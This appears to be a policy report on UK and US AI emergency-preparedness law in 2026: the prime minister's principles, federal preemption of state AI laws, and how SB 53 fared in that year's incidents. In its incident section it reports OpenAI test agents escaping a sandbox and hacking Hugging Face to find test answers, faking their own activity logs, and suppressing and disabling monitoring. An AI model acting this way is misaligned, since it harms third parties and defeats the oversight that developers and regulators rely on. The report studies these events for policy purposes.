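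None of this is government policy. A select committee can question and embarrass ministers, but it cannot make law, and a government with a majority can ignore its recommendations. The government normally has two months to reply to a committee's report, so its reply to this one is due in mid-January 2027.

### The prime minister's four principles

Burnham gave a partial answer on November 30, when the committee's chairman, Liam Byrne, questioned him in Parliament. He quoted passages from a letter that the AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) had sent him the day before. In them, AISI warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". AISI described itself as highly uncertain about this. Burnham added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security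 Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

He then set out four principles (transcribed in Byrne 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong at every level, and intervene. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents rapidly. Independent experts, possibly working inside the companies, should check how developers manage risks. AI should serve good purposes, and developers should keep their models out of the hands of bad actors.

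The second and third principles resemble what think tanks had been requesting since 2023, and Wasil and colleagues had recommended embedded experts. Byrne thought the principles echoed his committee's report. But they do not oblige companies to do anything, and Burnham presented them as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails" that would continue through the G20 presidency. The first principle also leaves open whether the developer or the government should be able to intervene. Only government intervention would require a new power, through the kind of law that CLTR described.

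### Why ministers have waited

The most detailed defence of the government's approach is Narayan's (2026) statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update*. Speaking on September 7, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents, Narayan stressed that these had all happened in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. Narayan said existing security measures and proper monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented them. If so, Britain's priority should be to get organisations to use existing controls.

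The government had also committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one to build a government capability for responding to incidents involving AI agents. The second resembles part of CLTR's preparation and response objectives, but it gives the government people and equipment rather than legal power over companies. Ministers were considering whether to strengthen official cybersecurity guidance and a forthcoming statutory code of practice to cover autonomous systems.

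Ministers also have reason to protect AISI's good relations with developers. One told Parliament that AISI was one of the only laboratories in the world to have worked with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic on Mythos (Westminster Brief). A company that fears a compulsory order may be less willing to share its unfinished models. Outside government, the former Conservative minister Lord Harper argued in the June debate that existing regulators should apply common principles, and opposed a single AI regulator (Parallel Parliament). Rough (2026) points out in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, that people still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. That disagreement makes it hard to write a legal threshold that will last.

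Critics reply that the voluntary system was tested in the summer, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. On September 4, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and whether the rules on reporting such incidents were adequate. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), requested a reply within two weeks. On September 14, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the law "patchy and confused" and noted that no single body coordinates AI regulation. The committee's evidence was mostly about discrimination, privacy and redress, so it bears only indirectly on emergencies, but the government will find it harder to decide who coordinates AI regulation during a crisis if it hasn't already done so.

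Ritchie proposed a modest alternative in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. Companies have already agreed to test their models before deployment, manage the risks and tell the government how they did it, so the law could enforce those promises. Ritchie argued that a single regulator for model design could even reduce the burden on the many businesses that use the models. The proposal is close to what Kyle described in November 2024.

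Narayan's evidence supports the critics more than he may have intended. If known controls would have prevented the break-ins, then several of the world's best-resourced AI organisations, including AISI, had failed to use them while they were optional. He also told Parliament that all the affected organisations had met their countries' cybersecurity standards. The controls therefore have to work where the model is running, because better defences elsewhere are not enough. In most cases the model is running on a foreign company's computers, and British guidance can only recommend controls there.

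The argument for waiting is stronger for a power to halt models than for a duty to report. A British halt order would often be hard to enforce abroad, and it could cut off hospitals and banks that depend on the model. A reporting duty would have neither problem, and California already has such a duty. On September 23, Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

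### Scores

The promised AI bill counts as "no action" because the King's Speech wording applied to a parliamentary session that has ended, and ministers have since said only that they are considering their options. The dates are those of the latest evidence.

| Country | Measure | Score | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK | Bill on frontier AI developers | No action (November 2026) | Promised in 2024; never introduced |
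| UK | Emergency powers to direct AI companies or restrict models | No action (November 2026) | The Civil Contingencies Act might cover a late-stage emergency |
| UK | Power to inspect AI developers and test models | Pending (November 2026) | In the cyber bill; depends on later regulations |
| UK | Sobel's shutdown amendment | No action (May 2026) | No sign that the Commons accepted it |
| UK | Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Pending (September 2026) | No government support |
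| UK | Duty on developers to report AI incidents | No action (November 2026) | Included in the prime minister's principles |
| UK | National AI Security Strategy | No action (November 2026) | None publicly known |
| UK | Government capability for responding to AI agent incidents | Pending (September 2026) | Funding committed; no power over companies |

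## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

In the United States, most of the binding duties on frontier developers come from state law, chiefly California's SB 53 and, from January 2027, New York's RAISE Act. Illinois has a similar law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which will also require outside audits. Congress could make all three largely unenforceable with one clause in a federal statute. Whether this lowered the country's score on incident reporting would depend on what the statute required instead.

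### How preemption works

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. Congress can preempt state laws by writing into a statute that states may not regulate a subject. Courts can also infer preemption, for instance when a company cannot obey both laws at once. A preempted state law is not repealed, but nobody can enforce it. Law360's *NY's Landmark Climate Change Superfund Law Blocked* reported that a federal judge blocked a New York law on compensation for carbon emissions on preemption grounds.

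A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states go further, while a ceiling stops states from adding anything. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states require employers to pay more. If Congress required AI companies to report incidents within 72 hours, New York could shorten the deadline to 24 hours under a floor but not under a ceiling.

When federal law limits how far states can regulate, a state can rarely avoid the limit by wording its law differently. Federal law bars states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses, so California banned the sale of certain pork instead. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because in practice it regulated how slaughterhouses operate. Bullock expects courts to treat state AI laws the same way, considering their effect on developers as well as their wording.

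### The moratorium of 2025

The first serious attempt came in May 2025, when the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, with no federal rules to take the place of state ones. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband grants. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said in late June that this put $42 billion of the states' money at risk. In the final version, the condition applied to states that wanted a share of an extra $500 million, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025).

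Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the moratorium, as did groups from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Cruz tried to save it by negotiating a five-year version with Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn (Route Fifty, *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium*, 2025). Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in moving to strike the whole provision.

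On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state AI enforcement from the budget bill. Trump signed the bill without it three days later, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*.

The opposition was less firm than the margin suggests. Cruz voted to remove the provision once he had lost, leaving Thom Tillis of North Carolina as the only vote to keep it. Some Republicans wanted to protect laws their own states had passed, or were worried about the internet grants, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). Blackburn said in a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill* that Congress could not block the states until it had passed preemptive laws of its own on children's safety and privacy. That position is compatible with voting for preemption later.

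The vote still mattered for emergency preparedness because a ban like the House's would probably have made SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed three months later, unenforceable from the first day. Republicans later tried to add a block on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, then dropped it, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

### The executive order of December 2025

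On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published as the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so this one told federal agencies to use the tools they had:

- The attorney general was to create an AI Litigation Task Force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
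- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
- States on that list would lose some of the remaining broadband money. Other agencies were to consider giving grants only to states that agreed not to enforce such laws while the money lasted.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
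- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs".

The FCC's task came closest to incident reporting, but no resulting standard is publicly known. The commission regulates communications networks and would have had to show that Congress had given it authority over AI developers. The funding condition is cruder but does not require the federal government to win in court, because a state that signed an agreement would suspend its own law.

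The order also told officials to draft a law for Congress that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centre infrastructure and the state governments' own use of AI. The order did not exempt state laws on catastrophic risk. The White House published its recommendations on March 20, 2026, calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

The FTC was due to issue its statement by March 11 but did not put a draft out for comment until July 1. The draft's main target was Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms, which has little to do with emergencies. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

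### Lawsuits, and the laws nobody has sued over

Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI law, but the legislature rewrote it before any judge ruled. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, which relies mostly on notices to consumers, on May 14, 2026. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hurried the change, but they weren't the only cause, since the original law was already controversial within Colorado.

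No federal lawsuit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act is publicly known, and New York went ahead with preparations to enforce the RAISE Act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that on November 17 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the law, and that the state had already opened registration for large developers.

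The December order suggests two legal arguments against these laws. One is that a state is regulating business beyond its borders. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in small pens, even though most of the farms were in other states. The other is that compulsory disclosure violates the First Amendment. SB 53's published safety plans are probably more vulnerable to this argument than its confidential incident reports, since a company can more easily argue that public disclosure is forced speech.

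Despite the order, states were increasingly regulating AI six months later, the Associated Press reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

### The drafts of 2026

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Reps. Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, would pair federal duties on frontier developers with a three-year override of state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The draft was a compromise between Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium, and Trahan, who had favoured more oversight.

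That phrase has no settled legal meaning. Bullock thinks it would reach well beyond the three frontier laws, because the draft defined development to include everything from setting training objectives to deciding whether a model was safe to deploy. It would almost certainly have blocked parts of a Texas law against building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also have blocked state rules on children's chatbots, if a company could comply only by changing how it trained the model. Bullock would accept federal reporting, transparency and audit rules that replaced only the state versions of those rules. He worries more about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as models become more dangerous.

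The FRONTIER Act, which the same two members introduced in July, came much nearer to that trade. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in just three areas, all concerning catastrophic risk: transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. But the clause has no three-year limit. It is also unclear whether the word "new" exempts duties already in force. A state could argue that it does, while a developer would point out that the bill forbids states to "enforce" such duties as well as adopt them.

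The Senate negotiators' stalled draft would also have overridden some state laws. On November 19, Trahan's revised summary of the FRONTIER Act instead called for "floor preemption", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, so a floor has better prospects there than it had in July. It would still need the support of the Senate and of a president who has been asking for the opposite for a year.

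### One national rule or fifty

Trump, Cruz and Obernolte all argue for a national standard. The main complaint in the December order is that a patchwork of 50 regimes burdens companies, especially start-ups. This is a fair complaint about AI laws in general, but a weak one about frontier laws because they apply only to developers training at enormous scale. New York also adopted most of California's definitions, and a developer could satisfy both states' reporting deadlines by meeting the shorter one.

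Bullock makes a better case for federal rules, even though he opposes broad preemption. He argues that only the federal government has the expertise and legal authority to regulate a serious national security risk, and that it needs years of practice first. He notes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare, general safety plan, and that California has no realistic way to demand a better one. In Illinois, companies will pay their own auditors, and the law gives the state no explicit power to write rules for those auditors, so they may compete by being lenient. A federal agency could set minimum standards and license the auditors, but only if it were willing to, and Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

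EPIC, Cantwell and the state officials who fought the moratorium take the other side. Alan Butler, EPIC's president, wrote after the December order that the US president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. The practical argument is that states have acted and Congress has not, so a federal ceiling would leave the country relying on Congress, the slower legislature, to correct mistakes. Bullock worries that a law good enough for 2026 could stay in place long after it had become inadequate.

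The two arguments conflict less than they seem to in the political debate, because minimum federal standards would build federal expertise while still letting states go further. But they would not give companies a single rulebook, which was much of what Obernolte's side wanted.

### What would remain of the reporting duties

The July FRONTIER Act would set a stricter incident-reporting duty than any state has now, because companies would have to report stolen model weights and loss of control even when nobody is hurt. State attorneys general who opted in to receive the reports could sue companies that failed to file them.

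| State measure | Under the July ceiling | Under a floor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reports in California and New York | A federal duty replaces them | The federal duty probably replaces the weaker parts; states may add more |
| California's summaries of risk from internal use | Reports to Commerce replace them | Stay if more protective |
| Outside audits in Illinois | Federal audits replace them | Stay if more protective |
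| Whistleblower protections in SB 53 | Probably stay | Stay |
| A future state power to halt a model | Probably allowed | Allowed |

The last two rows follow from how narrowly the July text defines its three areas. Those areas do not include emergency shutdown orders of the kind California's officials recommended in November, or protecting an employee from dismissal. However, a state could not require a developer to get safety approval before releasing a model, because the bill counts that as auditing.

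The federal ceiling on state laws has two weaknesses. First, the Commerce Department could raise but not lower the thresholds that decide which developers the law covers, so coverage could shrink without a vote in Congress, and no state could fill the gap. Second, large developers would have up to a year to publish their federal safety plans, but the clause blocking state laws would take effect without a delay. For some months, a company might not have to publish a plan under either federal or state law.

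Under a floor, states could keep experimenting. A proposed second version of the RAISE Act would require audits by state-licensed auditors and might limit the computing power companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). The July ceiling would block the audits, while a floor would allow them if they were stricter than the federal ones. But the meaning of "more protective" would have to be decided, because a state rule could have a later deadline than the federal rule and a broader definition of an incident. Unless Congress says whether to compare whole laws or single clauses, developers and states will probably settle the question in court.

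## How the adopted measures performed in the incidents of 2026

When AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems in 2026, California's SB 53 had been in force for just over six months, the federal testing agreements were almost two years old, and Trump's order on frontier models had been in place for about five weeks. None of these measures is known to have given officials any warning, and the two companies ended the break-in themselves. Later that year, companies that had no duty to warn the US government gave it early warning of a different danger.

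### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could attack software. It had switched off some safeguards for the test and was relying on an isolated environment to keep the agents off the internet. The agents got out, used a shared internal service as a message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was intended for release.

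Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | Event | Who knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 26 | An agent gets onto the internet | A team at OpenAI notices forbidden access in late May |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents cause an outage | Security staff, who don't see the wider problem |
| July 10–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, by July 16 at the latest |
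| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack and says it has told law enforcement | The public, but not who was responsible |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests | OpenAI's security team |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | OpenAI |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |
| August 26 | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | The public, in much more detail |

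The first known report to a public body therefore came from the victim. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company had gone to law enforcement agencies, but it could not tell them whose AI agents these were. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but gives no date and names no agency. OpenAI's first statement (2026) described contacts with Hugging Face, the owners of other affected services and a software vendor, but mentioned no public body.

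Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. OpenAI said that its security team discovered the activity and that it notified Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control of the agents. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after somebody had notified the FBI. The Reuters version fits OpenAI's own dates, which put its alert three days after Hugging Face's announcement. Law enforcement therefore probably knew about the attack before OpenAI did.

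OpenAI had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The company later estimated that the current version of the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In its shorter public summary, OpenAI used the stronger wording "should have".

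### Why SB 53 did not require a report

At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, Mission Local reported. Because nobody had died or been injured, the attack could have qualified only under the law's clause on models that deceive their developers.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had tested that clause against the facts known in July. KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion as covering only tests designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour, whereas OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. They were less sure that the agents had deceived OpenAI, because nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had hidden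 what they were doing. The hardest requirement to meet was that the deception show a materially greater catastrophic risk, because the attack had injured nobody and done limited financial damage.

Some of the missing evidence became available two weeks after the hearing. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour, and METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This makes it much easier to argue that the incident involved deception. On catastrophic risk, a state lawyer arguing for reporting could quote OpenAI's own description of the incident as a "warning shot" for the world. The emergency office has given no public sign that it has reconsidered.

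No report under SB 53 about any of the 2026 incidents is publicly known, but the reports are confidential, so OpenAI may have filed one voluntarily. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If that happened in ordinary use, the law's exclusion for tests would not apply, so OpenAI is more likely to have been required to report it than the July attack.

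While the law was still a bill, legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Mission Local he believed that SB 1047, his earlier bill, would have covered the attack. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but have since called for a stronger SB 53.

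A broader reporting duty might have helped. If California had required a report within 15 days of an agent's first unauthorised internet access, OpenAI's would have been due around mid-June, almost a month before the break-in, because its team noticed such access in late May. But the team would have had to recognise that the event was reportable, and OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 outage did not know about the message board. The report would also have contained only a few sentences.

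OpenAI published far more than that by choice, but it also set the limits of the outside investigation. METR and Redwood examined 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, and agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. That period excludes the warning signs in May and the six days after July 13, when agents were moving further into OpenAI's own network. A regulator with investigative powers could have asked about both periods.

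### What officials in Washington and London could do

By July 23, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* (2026). The main published accounts describe no role for CAISI or CISA. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported that the FBI declined to comment, so there may have been an undisclosed investigation.

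The June order was badly suited to this case because its framework was not ready until August and the main model in the attack had no planned release. Officials had worked with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 launched, but they could not have learned from that model what a different one was doing inside the company.

Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws, opened on July 14, while the agents were still active in OpenAI's network. The agents had used several previously unreported flaws, the kind the clearinghouse was set up to collect reports of. OpenAI said it told the maker of the affected internal software directly. There is no sign that it also notified Gold Eagle, although a direct warning was probably the quickest way to get a fix.

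After the incident, the final text of the White House framework still contained no process for publicly reporting incidents that advanced models cause before release, sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The sources said the White House showed companies the text in early August without letting them copy it. The framework remains unpublished, so a confidential process might exist.

Britain's AISI had at least measured the relevant ability. In its July statement, OpenAI cited an AISI evaluation which found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to sustain long, complex cyber operations. Voluntary testing is supposed to produce findings like this, and this one gave a fair idea of the danger. But AISI could not require OpenAI to test its models more safely, and nothing published shows that AISI had seen the research model.

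As far as is known, no official knew whose agents were attacking Hugging Face during the attack, so officials had nobody to send a stop order to. Once OpenAI realized the agents were its own, it deactivated and encrypted the research model, paused some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold without being ordered to.

A halting power would have mattered more when OpenAI decided what to restart. By September 9, according to Axios, OpenAI had released Astra, its first model to reach its highest cybersecurity risk threshold. No law required an official to approve the release. The Commerce Department might have tried export controls again, and a state attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, but neither is known to have tried to block it.

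### The incidents at other companies

In July, KQED pointed out that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not mean that their models had caused no incidents. By the end of September, *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) covered incidents at Google, Anthropic and Meta as well as OpenAI.

Anthropic disclosed four cases between July 30 and September 9. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, it reported that Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that the systems were real, but found no attempt at concealment. If that is right, California's deception clause would not apply. UK government testers reported a separate case,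 the clearest known example of a public body finding an incident itself.

CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. These dates do not show when each company knew or whether it told a government before the public found out. SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic and Meta cases, Mission Local reported, so any warning to California about them would have been voluntary.

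OpenAI's July announcement did not cover everything its agents had done. In early September, Reuters linked the company to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents had hijacked a German website.

### A lawsuit and subpoenas under older laws

In 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had approved OpenAI's restructuring under an agreement, separate from SB 53, that included security commitments. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. He announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16.

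The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than frontier AI. Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. He also argues that the company misled the public about its precautions. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

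According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Many of the other cases may have been trivial. Still, officials with legal powers got a fuller count than the public had, even though OpenAI was already publishing detailed reports. Bonta says the count was far from complete, and accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages.

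According to Boone, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. His complaint has some merit. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that, under voluntary reporting, companies that disclose more attract more scrutiny. Bonta's case draws partly on OpenAI's own publications, so lawyers at another company could easily conclude that it should publish less.

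The civil penalties might be small. Each defendant faces $2,500 per violation, so if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter much more, but no ruling is publicly known.

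Other officials also had to ask for information after the event. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced a joint demand by 15 states. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry on September 10 (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the think tank IAPS, suggested that Congress ask whether OpenAI had an internal rule for telling the government about such events and whether staff had followed it.

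In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The inquiry began that summer and relied on the commission's power over unfair and deceptive business practices. CBS News reported that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The commission is not known to have accused either company of breaking the law.

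These older laws applied even if no one had been hurt, so they covered cases that SB 53 did not. But enforcement was slow. Bonta filed his suit four months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and by then OpenAI had already decided for itself what to stop and what to resume.

### The cryptography warning

In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had "promptly reported" the cryptographic weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Three federal agencies had already issued a public warning on December 2.

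Ollie Whitehouse of the National Cyber Security Centre said the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. AISI's good relations with both companies are not known to have given Britain an earlier warning.

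The US government then gave the public a confusing message. The three agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA, in its own notice that day, called them a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both can be true, since a significant threat need not be immediate. The NSA also did not explain which discovery it meant, and Anthropic had published unrelated research on newer encryption standards two days earlier. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies and the administration coordinated their statements after a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

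The two companies were willing to warn the government, but a company can warn only of a danger it has noticed, and it may not notice one if its monitoring is switched off. Noticing the danger was easier in this case because the researchers were looking for weaknesses in cryptography and knew what they had found. In July, OpenAI could not have warned anyone about the attack on Hugging Face while it was under way, because by its own account it did not discover the agents' activity until July 19.

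Outsiders cannot check how prompt the December warning was either, because the companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. Nor can they know how many other dangers companies have found and not disclosed. California's count of more than 80 incidents is the best evidence so far of how much can stay out of public view, although OpenAI might have told some officials about them privately.

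## Why narrow measures and sweeping powers fared differently

Narrow measures did better than sweeping ones. By December 2026, California had a reporting law in force and New York's was due to start within weeks, but neither Congress, Parliament nor any state was known to have passed a law for halting a model. The table combines the scores from the earlier sections, with breadth based on the four questions used to sort proposals.

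| Function | Breadth | US federal | US states | UK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring | Narrow | Training reports: revoked. CAISI agreements, 30-day access, White House Accord: voluntary. Quarterly reporting rule: no action | California's summaries of internal-use risk: binding in statute | Access for AISI: voluntary. Statutory basis for AISI: pending. Reporting by developers: no action |
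| Monitoring | Mixed | Compulsory testing before release: pending | None scored | Power to inspect developers and test models: pending |
| Incident reporting | Narrow | Two reporting bills, whistleblower protections: pending | California's reports and whistleblower protections: binding in statute. New York's reports: pending until January 1, 2027. New York's whistleblower protections: no action | Duty on developers, pilot database: no action |
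| Early warning and coordination | Narrow | Pentagon committee: binding in statute. Gold Eagle, AI task force: binding by executive action. TRAINS, exercises: voluntary. Information centre, response playbooks, channel to China: pending. 2024 memorandum: revoked. Emergency threshold, capability coordinator: no action | None scored | Capability for responding to agent incidents: pending. Loss-of-control scenario, exercises, security strategy: no action |
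| Halting authority | Narrow | AI Kill Switch Act: pending. Anthropic's draft: no action | None scored | None scored |
| Halting authority | Mixed | MONITOR Act: pending | New York's release ban: rejected | Superintelligence ban: pending |
| Halting authority | Sweeping | Export controls on two models: revoked. FRONTIER Act orders: pending. SAFE AI Act, Center for AI Policy's powers: no action | SB 1047: rejected. Emergency shutdown authority: no action | Emergency powers, Sobel's amendment: no action |

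SB 1047 counts as sweeping because it applied to the owners of computing clusters, depended on a judgement of "unreasonable risk" and could have stopped a model. New York's release ban counts as rejected because the legislature voted to delete it. The UK's promised AI bill and the Senate negotiators' draft are left out because nobody published their text.

The lead of narrow measures over sweeping powers is smaller than it looks. Most of the binding entries cover only how officials organise themselves, and those count as narrow almost by definition because they cover no firms. Among the duties on companies, only SB 53's were in force. The sweeping proposals are also recent, and only SB 1047 and the Center for AI Policy's model bill were more than two years old. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors published their full draft on December 2, 2026, so "no action" a few days later is hardly a defeat.

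Two cases fit poorly with the common view that narrow measures fared better. Trump revoked the federal duty to report on AI training, and British ministers have not proposed a duty to report AI incidents, although it would affect only a handful of companies. A binding duty on AI companies may have little chance of adoption unless it is narrow, but being narrow does not guarantee adoption.

### Two bills by the same senator

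The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from California. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, and the legislature passed both. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), lists most of what Wiener dropped from the first bill, and the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* lists the rest.

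| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required before training | Not required |
| Release at unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned; developers publish their risk assessments |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Ordinary deadline for incidents | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Owners of computing clusters | Had to assess customers training large models | Not covered |
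| New state body | Board of Frontier Models | None; existing agencies do the work |
| Who can change which models count | The board | The legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |
| Highest fine | 10% of the computing cost of training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have covered models that cost at least $100 million to train. For a model at that minimum, a first violation could have led to a fine of about $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53.

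In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill covered too little. By regulating only the largest and most expensive models, he wrote, it could give the public "a false sense of security", when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored how people used a system. The bill would have applied strict standards to a large model even for trivial tasks, whether or not the model handled sensitive data or made important decisions. He did not mention the shutdown duty (the "kill switch"), the release ban or the attorney general's power to seek an injunction.

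Newsom wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do and where they were heading. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he rejected opponents' common arguments that there was no problem to solve and that a state should not regulate national security risks.

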